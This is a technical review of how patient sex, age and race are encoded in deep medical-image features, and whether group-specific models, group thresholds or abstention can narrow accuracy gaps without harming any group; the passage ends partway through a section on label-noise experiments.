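# Sex, age and race in deep image features, and what this means for group-specific models and abstention in medical imaging

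## Background: image features, patient groups and two remedies for unequal accuracy

Deep neural networks can classify many kinds of medical image, such as close-up photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays and scans of the retina. Their accuracy often differs between groups of patients. For instance, a network may identify malignant moles more reliably in younger people than in older people. Researchers call the patient characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, age band or self-reported race, a sensitive attribute. Researchers in fair machine learning have proposed two remedies that aim to help the worse-served group without hurting anyone else. A hospital can use a separate model, or a separate part of a model, for each group. Or it can have the model make no prediction on some cases and send those to a clinician. These networks often hold enough information to recover a patient's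 sex, age or race even though nobody supplied it as an input, and whether either remedy works on images may depend on this.

### From image to diagnosis

A typical network has two parts. The backbone, a long stack of layers, turns the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector or embedding. The head, a small final classifier, turns that list into a diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined a network whose feature vector has 1,024 numbers. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used ready-made backbones that produce 512 or 768. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, so researchers can't look up which one, if any, stands for sex.

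The head is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the feature vector by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between zero and one. The backbone does all the complicated processing.

Developers normally train both parts on all patients together. They choose a loss, which grows as the prediction departs from the recorded diagnosis, and adjust the weights to minimise the average loss over the training patients. This is called empirical risk minimisation, and the result is the pooled model. The sensitive attribute is not an input and does not appear in the calculation, but group size still matters because the average loss is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by that group's share of the data. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays that Glocker and colleagues used, 78% of the scans come from White patients and 7% from Black patients. Cutting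 the loss among White patients by 0.01 therefore improves the average as much as cutting it by about 0.11 among Black patients. This does no harm if one set of weights suits everybody, but training will favour the larger group if the groups need different weights.

### Two kinds of unequal accuracy

Turning a score into a yes or no requires a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of patients with the condition who score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition who do. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

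A model can have the same AUC in two groups but different error rates. Glocker and colleagues tested a model that predicts the label "no finding", so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classes as healthy. They set a single threshold that gave a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. On MIMIC-CXR, another public X-ray collection, the AUC was 0.85 for both White and Black patients, but the false positive rate was 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients. The true positive rate was also higher for Black patients, at 80% against 75%. The model ranked patients equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold fell at a different point in each group's range of scores. Part of the difference came from the make-up of the test set. After the researchers resampled it so that the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease, the two false positive rates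 were 20% and 21%.

Skin lesions are a case where the ranking itself is worse in one group. HAM10000 is a collection of 10,015 dermatoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin) covering seven diagnoses. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged the seven diagnoses into "benign" and "malignant", divided the patients at age 60, and trained a pooled model using ResNet-18, a standard backbone with 512 features. Averaged over three runs, the AUC was 0.841 overall but 0.751 in the worse-served age group, 13 points below the other. Given one malignant and one benign lesion from the same age group, the model ranks them correctly about three times in four in the worse-served group and seven times in eight in the other.

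Other evidence suggests that skin lesion classifiers are less accurate for older patients. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the ISIC archive, which includes HAM10000. They built training sets with mostly younger patients, mostly older patients or an even mix, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and equal numbers of men and women. With minor exceptions, the AUC fell as age rose, whichever mix they used. They suspect that wrinkles, uneven pigment and visible blood vessels in older skin mask the signs of a lesion, but they did not test this. A hospital-based study of a different algorithm, *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also found a higher AUC in patients under 35 than in the oldest patients.

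The 13-point gap may not be purely a failure of the model. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) points out that age in HAM10000 is related to both the diagnosis and the look of the skin. The older group may therefore just be a harder set of cases. The labels could also explain some of the gap, because Tan and colleagues, following earlier work, count basal cell carcinoma as benign, although it is a skin cancer and mostly affects older people.

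### Reading the group from the features

If a feature vector had only two numbers, each patient could be plotted as a dot on a plane. A linear head would then be a straight line that gives every dot on one side a positive diagnosis. Men and women are linearly separable in these features if some straight line has all the men on one side and all the women on the other. If the two groups overlap, even the best line leaves some patients on the wrong side, and if they are thoroughly mixed, no line separates them better than chance.

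The line that separates the sexes in image features may differ from the line that separates sick patients from healthy ones. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with drawings of coloured shapes. In one, colour changes from left to right and shape from top to bottom, so a person can sort perfectly by either while ignoring the other. In another, the line dividing the colours nearly coincides with the line dividing the shapes, so sorting by colour also sorts by shape. The lines for sex and disease could be arranged in either way.

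Real feature vectors have too many dimensions to draw, so researchers use a probe. They freeze the backbone, discard the disease head, and train a new head to predict the sensitive attribute from the same features. The AUC of the new head on unseen patients measures how well it recovers the group. Researchers also commonly use probes to test general feature quality. For example, *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) uses them to measure how well a straight boundary separates images of dividing cells from other images.

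The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the limits of probes. A high score is evidence that the information is present, but a low score can mean either that it is absent or that the probe was too simple to find it. Neither result shows that the disease head relies on the information. In this report, an attribute is encoded if a probe can read it from the features, and used if removing that information changes the diagnosis.

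Plots can also hide group information. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined networks that learn by matching images to text. Two-dimensional plots of their features showed no visible clusters by sex, age or race, yet simple probes recovered sex and age better than chance. For race, linear probes failed on some networks where a small neural network succeeded. Whether features appear to "mix" the groups can therefore depend on the method used to check.

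Subgroup separability is the broader term for how well a classifier can predict a patient's group from an image or its features. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured it by training whole networks to predict the group directly from images, and got AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986 depending on the attribute and the type of image. This method estimates how much information about the group the images contain, whereas a probe on a disease model estimates how much of that information remains in features the backbone learned for another purpose.

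### Splitting the model

The general method for a split, or decoupled, model is to train a classifier for each group, look up which group a person belongs to, and apply that group's classifier (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017, *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*). With an image network, developers can choose how much of the network to split.

The simplest option is a group threshold, where all patients share the backbone and the head and only the threshold differs between groups. This can correct mismatched false positive rates like those Glocker and colleagues saw, but it moves the true positive rate in the same direction. It cannot narrow the HAM10000 gap as measured by AUC, because a group's AUC depends only on the order of the scores within that group, which a new threshold does not change.

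A group head goes further by giving each group its own weights on the features, though all groups still share the backbone. The head is small, with 1,026 adjustable numbers for 512 features and two possible diagnoses. Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example of how separate classifiers can help. One measurement predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but a high value means "yes" in the majority and "no" in the minority. No single linear classifier can do better than chance in both groups, even with group membership as an extra input, while two separate ones make no mistakes. However, a group head can only reweight the features it receives, so if the backbone has discarded a sign of disease that matters mainly in older skin, the head cannot recover it.

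A group network also has its own backbone, so it can learn features that suit its own patients. Raumanns and colleagues trained some of their networks this way, on men only or on women only. Each network then has less training data, because it uses only one group's patients. As a compromise, Dwork and colleagues let each group's classifier learn from the other groups' data too, at a reduced weight between zero and one. A weight of zero separates the groups completely, and a weight of one gives ordinary pooled training.

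All of these require the patient's recorded attribute at diagnosis. Dwork and colleagues warn that some jurisdictions forbid such differential treatment for certain tasks, such as hiring, and that it is unclear how finely to divide people into groups. However, doctors already take age and sex into account, and clinics usually have both on file.

### Abstaining

An abstaining model makes no prediction on some cases and passes them to a clinician. The simplest rule is to abstain when the score falls within a band around the threshold, and a designer can set the band's width separately for each group. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model makes a prediction, so a model that makes predictions on 900 of 1,000 cases has a coverage of 90%. Accuracy on those 900 will usually be higher than on all 1,000, because the uncertain cases are left out. A fair comparison with the pooled model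 has to report each group's coverage alongside its accuracy, or the model could seem to do well on a group only because it rarely makes predictions for it. Abstention also takes up clinicians' time, and Tan and colleagues object to it for that reason.

### Fairness without harm

A method can easily narrow the accuracy gap between two groups by lowering accuracy for the better-served group, and it can also lower accuracy for both. In one of Tan and colleagues' comparisons on HAM10000, a method that removes information about sex from the features cut the AUC gap between men and women from 2.8 points to 0.8, but AUC fell for both sexes, with a drop of one point for the worse-served sex.

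Fairness without harm rules this out. Write L(*a*, *m*) for the average loss of model *m* on patients in group *a*. A new model does no harm if

L(*a*, new) ≤ L(*a*, pooled) for every group *a*.

The pooled model trivially meets this condition, so the condition must be combined with a second requirement, either a smaller gap between groups or a better result for the worst-off group. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) went further and wanted each group to do better with its assigned model than with the pooled model or any other group's model. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, connect these ideas to envy-freeness, the condition in economics that no participant prefers what another has received.

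The inequality concerns the whole patient population, which nobody observes, so researchers check it on a test set, often using AUC instead of loss. If a small group contains few patients with the disease, a difference of half a point in either direction can be due to chance.

### The puzzle

Two arguments conclude that splitting an ordinary image network will achieve little, and they start from opposite premises.

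One possible reason that training a separate model for each group fails is that the image features already reveal the group. By the reasoning of Jones and colleagues, if the groups are easy to tell apart, the pooled model already learns a separate mapping from image to diagnosis for each group. A group-specific model would only relearn its group's mapping from fewer patients.

The other explanation is that splitting fails because the features do not reveal the group. Tan and colleagues argue that medical images are often hard to separate by sensitive attribute using a network's features, so group-specific heads and abstention rules both have little group information to use.

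## The case for giving each group its own model

The argument for separate models starts from two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (do the best you can for the patient) and non-maleficence (do no harm). *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) uses these principles for medicine, while accepting equal performance across groups as a suitable aim in hiring or sentencing. Under them, each group should get the most accurate model available, provided that no group is worse off as a result. A pooled model that is needlessly inaccurate for a minority does not meet this standard.

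Another argument is that doctors already use age and sex in diagnosis, so developers need a reason to withhold them from a model. Men and women show different patterns of heart disease, and models of cardiovascular risk often predict better when they include sex, as Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) note in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*.

### How pooling can fail a group

Ustun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small set of counts. Suppose doctors take two yes-or-no measurements, which gives four possible feature values. Among the patients for whom both answers are "no", the two groups look like this:

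| | With disease | Without disease | Best prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 101 | Negative | 50 |
| Group B | 100 | 50 | Positive | 50 |
| Pooled | 150 | 151 | Negative | 150 |

The pooled model predicts "negative" for everyone because negatives outnumber positives by one. It makes 150 errors, 100 of them in group B. Separate models would make 100 errors, 50 in each group.

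At the other three feature values the pattern is reversed, with 101 positives and 50 negatives in group A and 50 positives and 100 negatives in group B. The pooled model again predicts the label that is more common in group A. Over all four values, separate models have an error rate of 33% in both groups, while the pooled model has 33% in A and 67% in B. The pooled model favors A because A has one more patient than B at each value. Forcing it to be equally accurate in both groups does not help, because its error rate is then 50% in each.

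The gain from splitting depends on the two groups sharing the same feature value. A patient from A and a patient from B have identical measurements but need opposite predictions, so no model that uses only the measurements can be right about both groups. If a third measurement were "yes" for everyone in A and "no" for everyone in B, a flexible enough pooled model could learn to predict "negative" for one group and "positive" for the other. It would then make the same 100 errors as the separate models, so splitting would gain nothing.

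The simplest way to supply a third measurement of this kind is to give the pooled model the patient's group as an extra input, but the model must be flexible enough to use it. The reversed-measurement example of Dwork and colleagues shows that a linear classifier can fail even with this input. They also define a general measure, the cost of coupling. For a given family of classifiers, it is the largest possible gap, over all possible populations, between the average loss of the best single classifier and that of the best set of separate ones. They prove that it is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, even when the group is an input. This means that for some population, the best single linear classifier has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than a separate pair. For decision trees of unlimited size, the cost of coupling is zero, because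 such a tree can branch on the group and then classify each group differently.

These are worst cases that Dwork and colleagues constructed for a proof, so they do not predict the gap in a real hospital. But they show that the value of splitting depends on both the features and the family of models, and later work on the benefit of splitting describes this dependence more precisely. An image network has a flexible backbone and a rigid linear head, so neither extreme is enough to determine whether splitting would help it.

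### Training the separate classifiers

The procedure of Dwork and colleagues has two steps. A learning algorithm first produces several classifiers for each group, each of which gives a different number of positive predictions. The developer then picks one classifier per group so that the combination minimises a joint loss, a formula that states how much accuracy to trade for smaller differences between groups. One of their examples, for two groups with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, is

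(1 − λ)(*e*₁ + *e*₂) + λ|*e*₁ − *e*₂|,

where λ is a number between zero and one that sets the weight on equality. Dwork and colleagues show that λ should not exceed 1/2. Take error rates of 10% and 30%. With λ = 0.8 the joint loss is 0.24, and it drops to 0.12 if the better-served group's error rises to 30%, so the formula rewards harming that group. With λ = 0.5 the joint loss is 0.30 before and after, so there is nothing to gain from it.

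Their analysis also gives the best weight for other groups' data when training a group's classifier. The weight is zero once the group has enough patients of its own, and it rises towards one when the group is small and classifiers that do well on other groups also do well on it.

Dwork and colleagues tried the method on 47 public datasets. The datasets had no real sensitive attributes, so the researchers used an arbitrary yes-or-no column instead. Splitting reduced the loss on many of the datasets and increased it on fewer. When the separate classifiers did not borrow data from other groups, a single classifier with the group as an input did significantly better on a number of datasets.

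### Two preference guarantees

Ustun and colleagues warn that a group with little data may be worse off with its own classifier, and that borrowing from other groups does not always prevent this. They therefore require two guarantees before anyone replaces a pooled model with separate ones. Here *m*ₐ is the model assigned to group *a*, and the loss L is the error rate.

- Rationality: L(*a*, *m*ₐ) ≤ L(*a*, pooled) for every group *a*. This is the no-harm condition under another name.
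- Envy-freeness: L(*a*, *m*ₐ) ≤ L(*a*, *m*ᵦ) for every pair of groups *a* and *b*. Each group does at least as well with its own model as with any other group's.

Envy-freeness adds a check that no group would do better with another group's model. If older patients would get better diagnoses from the model for younger patients, something went wrong in training, even if both models beat the pooled one. Ustun and colleagues explain that a group would do better to withhold its age or sex if rationality fails, and to lie about it if envy-freeness fails.

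Neither guarantee requires the gap between groups to shrink. In one test on sleep apnoea data, separate models for six groups violated neither guarantee, yet the largest difference in accuracy between groups grew by 12.5 points because some groups gained much more than others.

Both guarantees hold automatically on the training data if each group's classifier makes the fewest possible errors on that group. They are harder to ensure for new patients. Ustun and colleagues derive a sufficient group size, which grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers the training method could produce and with the inverse square of the smallest advantage that the group's own model shows in training. Halving the advantage therefore quadruples this size. By the same formula, a separate linear head should need far fewer patients than a separate network, because there are far fewer possible heads.

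### Growing and pruning a tree of attributes

With several attributes, a developer must also decide how finely to divide the patients. Sex and two age bands make four groups, but there may be too few young women to train a separate model for them. Ustun and colleagues search for a good partition by growing a tree and then pruning it.

The tree starts as a single pooled model. At each step the algorithm considers dividing each current group by each attribute not yet used to divide it. It skips divisions that would leave too few patients in any part, and for each remaining division it trains a new classifier on each part. It then computes each candidate tree's violation score, which is an upper limit on the probability that some group would prefer the pooled model or another group's model. The score is low when groups are large and their own models have a clear advantage. The algorithm keeps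 the tree with the lowest score and repeats until no division is possible. One possible result is a tree with three models, for young men, older men and all women.

The algorithm prunes using patients it set aside earlier. For each tree produced during pruning, statistical tests compare each group's errors under its own model with its errors under the pooled model and under every other model. The algorithm discards a tree if any group has significantly more errors under its own model than under one of the alternatives. From the remaining trees it picks the best by a criterion the developer chooses, such as the lowest error in the worst-served group. The tests cover the smallest groups that the attributes define, even where several of them share a model, so they can detect harm to older women in a tree that splits only by sex.

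These tests assume that each group prefers its own model unless the data show otherwise, which data from a small group can rarely do. Ustun and colleagues call this viewpoint optimistic and mention the stricter alternative of splitting only when there is positive evidence of a gain.

They tested the method on five datasets, covering income, two measures of reoffending, sleep apnoea and lung cancer. With linear classifiers that directly minimise the number of errors, the method produced no significant violation on the test data in any of the five. Training a separate logistic regression for every group produced violations in three. The group that gained most improved by 30.8 points in the sleep apnoea data, where six groups shared only two models, and by 2.8 points in the lung cancer data.

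More recent work tries to keep these guarantees without using the recorded attribute. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* trains separate models for groups that the method itself identifies, which also avoids having to decide in advance how to combine several attributes.

### When using the attribute makes a group worse off

The most serious objection comes from within this camp, in *When Personalization Harms Performance* by Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023). They examined what happens when developers use group attributes as they usually do, without a procedure that protects each group. They call a model personalised if it takes these attributes as inputs or has a separate version for each group. They consider this use of the attributes fair if it meets the rationality and envy-freeness conditions, which anyone can check by training one more model without the attributes and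 comparing errors for each group.

Their opening example is a logistic regression that screens 1,152 people for sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex as inputs cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Women under 30 gained most, with error falling from 38.1% to 26.8%. But error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These two groups contained only 123 women and 49 men, so the increases amount to about three more errors among the women and one or two more among the men. This example alone is therefore weak evidence.

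Suriyakumar and colleagues also give causes of this harm, one of which does not depend on small numbers. Developers commonly add one adjustment for sex and another for age. In a hypothetical group of 24 healthy young women, 27 healthy older men, 25 ill young men and 25 ill older women, a model without age or sex predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. With one adjustment for being young and one for being female, the best linear model makes only 24 errors, but all 24 are young women, for whom the original model was always right. Because the two adjustments are added together, the model cannot give the combination of young and female its own effect. Model selection is another cause, because developers who choose between two versions by average error will tend to choose the one that suits the larger group.

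Training a separate model for each combination of attributes removes the problem with the adjustments but leaves less data for each model. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested three ways of using the attributes on six clinical datasets: simple adjustments, one adjustment per combination, and separate models. Logistic regression with simple adjustments, which they describe as the standard choice in clinical prediction, produced a statistically significant violation for at least one group in four of the six datasets when they measured error, and in five when they measured AUC or the reliability of the predicted risks.

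The results for fully separate logistic regressions are the most relevant to splitting. The table shows the change in test AUC relative to a model without group attributes.

| Dataset | Cases | Groups | Overall | Best-off group | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | −0.060 | +0.039 | −0.190 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 6 | +0.053 | +0.119 | −0.005 |
| Cardiac, eICU | 1,341 | 4 | −0.007 | +0.096 | −0.104 |
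| Cardiac, MIMIC | 5,289 | 4 | +0.017 | +0.053 | +0.006 |
| Intensive care, SAPS score | 7,797 | 4 | −0.001 | +0.017 | −0.246 |
| Intensive care mortality | 25,366 | 6 | +0.033 | +0.114 | +0.011 |

In two of the three largest datasets, every group gained from splitting. The exception was SAPS, probably because its groups combine age with HIV status and few patients were HIV-positive. In the smallest dataset, one group lost 19 points of AUC. The results seem to depend on the size of the smallest group, not the size of the dataset. No technique was safest on every dataset, and the best choice for a given dataset could change when a neural network replaced logistic regression.

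Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking how the available models perform for each group, and then giving each group whichever one serves it best. They tested this on 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by sex and race. Simple adjustments for sex and race lowered the overall error in predicting death by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. For Black women, the adjusted model had an error rate of 55.5%, and a separate model cut that by more than 30 points. The test set held only about 410 patients across six groups, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the example shows that the same hospital could have reason to use a separate model for one group and a pooled model for another.

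### How hard it is to verify a benefit

This advice assumes that a hospital can tell which model serves a group best, which requires checking the models within each group, not just overall. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a clinical model that is better for the whole population than either treating everyone or treating no one. But the model is worse than treating no one among men, and worse than treating everyone among women.

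Checks within groups need a lot of data, though. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) prove that with 19 or more yes-or-no attributes, nobody could reliably verify a benefit for every group, even with data on all eight billion people alive. But 19 attributes define more than half a million groups, while a hospital that splits patients by sex and two age bands has only four. Such a hospital can easily meet their rule of thumb that each group should have more test patients than there are groups.

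Cornelis and colleagues extend this analysis with a formula that makes small gains look even harder to confirm. Confirming that both men and women gain at least one percentage point of accuracy, with no more than a 25% chance of a wrong verdict, requires about 11,000 test patients of each sex. The whole HAM10000 collection has fewer images than the test would need for one sex. A gain of five points requires about 440 patients of each sex. The formula assumes the least favourable case, and two models that agree on most patients are easier to compare. Still, when Cornelis and colleagues added age and race to a model that predicts long stays in intensive care, error appeared to rise by 2.2 points among the 696 younger non-white patients in the test set. They concluded that the data could not establish whether the attributes helped or harmed at their chosen threshold of 0.2 points.

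### From tables to images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, in which each patient is a row of measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Ustun and colleagues and Suriyakumar and colleagues used datasets with between 7 and 78 columns. People chose those columns before training, so patients from different groups can easily have similar values and still need different predictions. An image network, by contrast, has often learned its features from data pooled across groups.

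Dwork and colleagues ran one small test on images, using a method that resembles a group head. They took ready-made features from CaffeNet, an early image network, and trained linear classifiers to recognise photographs of people in suits, with either a single classifier for everyone or separate ones for men and women. The training set had 462 men in suits and 44 women in suits. The single classifier ranked a woman in a tuxedo among its top ten women in suits, while the separate classifiers ranked other pictures higher. This may mean that the single classifier had learned what a suit looks like mainly from men. Overall accuracy was the same, at 94.5%, and the single classifier found one more suit than the separate ones. Dwork and colleagues present the test as an anecdote, and with only 44 women in suits it could hardly have detected a modest gain for women.

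## The argument that readable groups make splitting redundant

Separate models can help when patients from different groups share the same measurements but need different predictions, as in the table of counts that Ustun and colleagues constructed. A man and a woman can easily have the same age and blood pressure, but their chest X-rays are much less likely to look alike, because an X-ray usually shows the patient's sex. If every image revealed the patient's group, separate models would be redundant.

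### From total probability to redundancy

The clearest version of this argument comes from Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. Write *x* for the image, *y* for the diagnosis and *a* for the group. By the law of total probability,

P(*y* | *x*) = Σₐ P(*y* | *x*, *a*) P(*a* | *x*).

The left side is the best prediction a model can make from the image alone. On the right, P(*y* | *x*, *a*) is the best prediction for a model that is also given the patient's group, and P(*a* | *x*) is the probability that a patient with this image belongs to group *a*. The best pooled prediction is therefore a weighted average of the group predictions, and the weights depend on how clearly the image shows the group.

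Suppose that patients with a certain image have an 80% chance of disease if they are in group A and a 20% chance if they are in group B. If the groups are equally large and the image contains no information about the patient's group, the pooled prediction is 50%, which is wrong for both. If the image indicates group A with 95% probability, the pooled prediction is 77%. If it indicates group A with certainty, the pooled prediction is 80%, the same as that of a separate model for group A. So if every image identifies the patient's group with certainty, the best pooled model and the best pair of separate models make identical predictions.

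This leaves a gap, because an image can contain information that the network discards. Jones and Glocker assume that ordinary training, with unlimited data, keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label and ignores the rest. On this assumption, the network keeps group information whenever it improves the prediction. They also use the assumption to criticise methods that strip group information from the features, arguing that if new patients resemble the training patients, removing information that the pooled model would have used lowers accuracy.

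A similar result holds for group thresholds. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) derives the most accurate classifier that keeps true positive rates close across two groups without taking group membership as an input. The classifier estimates the group from the other features and adjusts its threshold according to how confident the estimate is. When the group is easy to read from those features, this comes close to using a separate threshold for each group.

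### How much uncertainty a high AUC leaves

Real images don't fix the group perfectly, so the question becomes how much separate models could still gain. There is an exact answer for log-loss, a common training loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded diagnosis. With unlimited data and no restriction on the type of model, the lowest average log-loss from the image alone is H(*Y* | *X*), the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains after seeing the image. If the model also has the group, the lowest loss is H(*Y* | *X*, *A*). The difference is the conditional mutual information I(*Y*; *A* | *X*), as *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves for any added feature. Mutual information is symmetric, so

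H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *A*) = I(*Y*; *A* | *X*) = H(*A* | *X*) − H(*A* | *X*, *Y*) ≤ H(*A* | *X*).

The average gain from knowing the group cannot exceed the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing the image. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Researchers usually report separability as an AUC, which does not directly give this uncertainty. A conversion is possible under two assumptions: the groups are equally large, and a group classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread. Let *d* be the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The AUC is then Φ(*d*/√2), and a threshold midway between the centres classifies a share Φ(*d*/2) of patients correctly. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal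 BER and AUC*, give equivalent formulas. Eliminating *d* gives

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2).

The last step uses Fano's inequality, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) sets out in several forms. When there are only two groups, anyone who guesses a patient's group and then learns whether the guess was wrong knows the group. The uncertainty that remains about the group after the guess is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which is −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits for an error rate *e*.

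The table applies both steps to four of the AUCs that Jones and colleagues measured.

| Attribute and images | AUC | Accuracy in guessing the group | Upper limit on remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 0.986 | 94% | 0.33 bits |
| Race, MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 0.95 | 88% | 0.54 bits |
| Age, HAM10000 skin lesions | 0.803 | 73% | 0.85 bits |
| Sex, HAM10000 skin lesions | 0.723 | 66% | 0.92 bits |

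A classifier with an AUC of 0.986 still gets about one patient in 17 wrong. The limit of 0.33 bits is also large compared with the uncertainty about a typical diagnosis. If one patient in ten has a disease, that uncertainty is only 0.47 bits before anyone looks at an image. The limits in the other three rows are above 0.47 bits, so they rule nothing out for such a disease. Even high measured separability therefore does not make the attribute strictly redundant.

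These upper limits are loose, though. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the remaining uncertainty at an AUC of 0.986 is about 0.22 bits, compared with the limit of 0.33. A better group classifier might lower it further by extracting more information from the same images.

Splitting may not help even when there is room for a gain. If a mole with a certain appearance is equally likely to be malignant at any age, knowing the patient's age adds nothing, even if nobody could guess the age from the picture. *MinShap* (2026) proves that, for log-loss and similar losses, extra information cannot reduce the loss if and only if the label does not depend on it, given what the model already has. To know whether splitting helps, researchers must therefore measure how the link between image and diagnosis differs between groups, which a separability score does not show.

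The same derivation works with the feature vector in place of the image. Features cannot contain more information about the group than the image they came from, so the limit on the gain is at least as high for a group head as for a group network.

### The benefit of splitting for the worst-off group

Average loss can hide what happens to a small group. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, instead define the benefit of splitting by the group that fares worst:

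benefit = minₕ maxₐ L(*a*, *h*) − maxₐ minₕ L(*a*, *h*).

The first term is based on the single model *h* that performs best on its worst-served group. This model does not use the attribute as an input. The second term is based on the worst-served group when each group has its own best model. With unlimited data, the benefit is never negative, because each group could always use the single model.

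Wang and colleagues express the benefit in terms of each group's labelling function, yₐ(*x*), which is the probability of disease given the image and the group. One of their losses is the average absolute difference between the model's prediction and the labelling function. For this loss, the first theorem in the paper includes the upper bound

benefit ≤ √(mean squared disagreement) × √(1 − TV).

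The disagreement is the difference between the two labelling functions, averaged over whichever group gives the smaller result. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the groups have identical feature distributions and 1 if they share no feature values. The bound is zero if the labelling functions agree, because one model then fits both groups. It is also zero if TV is 1, because a single model can follow each group's labelling function in the region where that group's patients lie. A matching lower bound guarantees a benefit from splitting when the labelling functions differ and the feature distributions are similar. If the distributions are identical, the benefit is exactly half the average disagreement.

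The paper also gives an exact formula for the benefit, which is more informative than the bounds in the cases above. Suppose the two labelling functions differ by 0.4 for every image. Under the bell-curve assumption, the formula reduces to 0.4 times the error rate of the best group classifier. The benefit is 0.2 if the groups are impossible to tell apart. It is about 0.14 at the separability of sex in HAM10000, 0.11 for age in HAM10000, 0.05 for race on chest X-rays and 0.02 for sex on chest X-rays. High separability therefore removes most, but not all, of the possible benefit in this example. If the disagreement varies between images, the benefit depends most on how large it is among patients whose group is hard to read.

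These results assume that developers can use any model, however complicated. They can fail when developers must choose from a limited family, as Wang and colleagues show with a single feature. In one group the feature centres on −μ, and patients above −μ are positive. In the other it centres on μ, and patients below μ are positive. As μ grows, the groups become perfectly separable, yet any single threshold misclassifies at least half of one group. A model that predicts "positive" between −μ and μ classifies both groups almost perfectly. Readable groups therefore make splitting redundant only if the model family is flexible enough to use the group information. For a neural network with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues prove that the penalty for limited flexibility shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of hidden units.

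Their fourth theorem deals with limited data, in which case splitting can do harm. It bounds the benefit using the disagreement between the separately trained classifiers, the overlap of the groups in the training data, the training error, and an allowance for overfitting,

Ω = 4√((2*D* ln(6*n*) + 2 ln(8/δ))/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of patients in the smaller group, *D* measures the complexity of the family of classifiers, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. A linear classifier on 512 features has *D* = 513. With δ at 5%, Ω drops below 1, the largest possible loss, only when the smaller group has more than about 230,000 patients. The theorem shows what affects the outcome, but the bound is too loose to predict whether splitting will help on a dataset as small as HAM10000.

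Wang and colleagues checked the overall pattern on 40 public datasets, each with at least 8,000 rows per group. As in the tests by Dwork and colleagues, an arbitrary yes-or-no column defined the groups. They compared the best single classifier they could find for the worst-off group with separate classifiers, using logistic regression and decision trees of depth seven. Splitting helped little when the separate classifiers agreed. It helped a lot in the two datasets where the classifiers disagreed and the feature distributions were similar. Where both the classifiers and the distributions differed, splitting always helped logistic regression noticeably, but in some datasets it helped the more flexible trees only a little. This last comparison is the most relevant to image networks, because a linear head resembles logistic regression while the backbone is far more flexible than a small tree.

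### Evidence that pooled networks split themselves

Jones and colleagues tested whether real networks learn a separate rule for each readable group. In each training set, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy, so that the groups had different labelling functions. This imitates a group whose illness doctors often miss. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them on original labels.

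The relabelling multiplies every probability of disease in the affected group by 0.75. If an image has a true probability of 60%, the altered labels lower it to 45% in the affected group and leave it at 60% in the other. A network that can tell the groups apart learns both probabilities, so with a threshold of 50% it misses the disease only in the affected group. If it can't tell them apart and the groups are equally large, it learns the average given by the total-probability formula, 52.5%, and finds the disease in both. For an image with a true probability of 55%, that average would be about 48%, and the network would miss the disease in both groups. Low separability should therefore make the damage milder for the affected group and spread it evenly across both.

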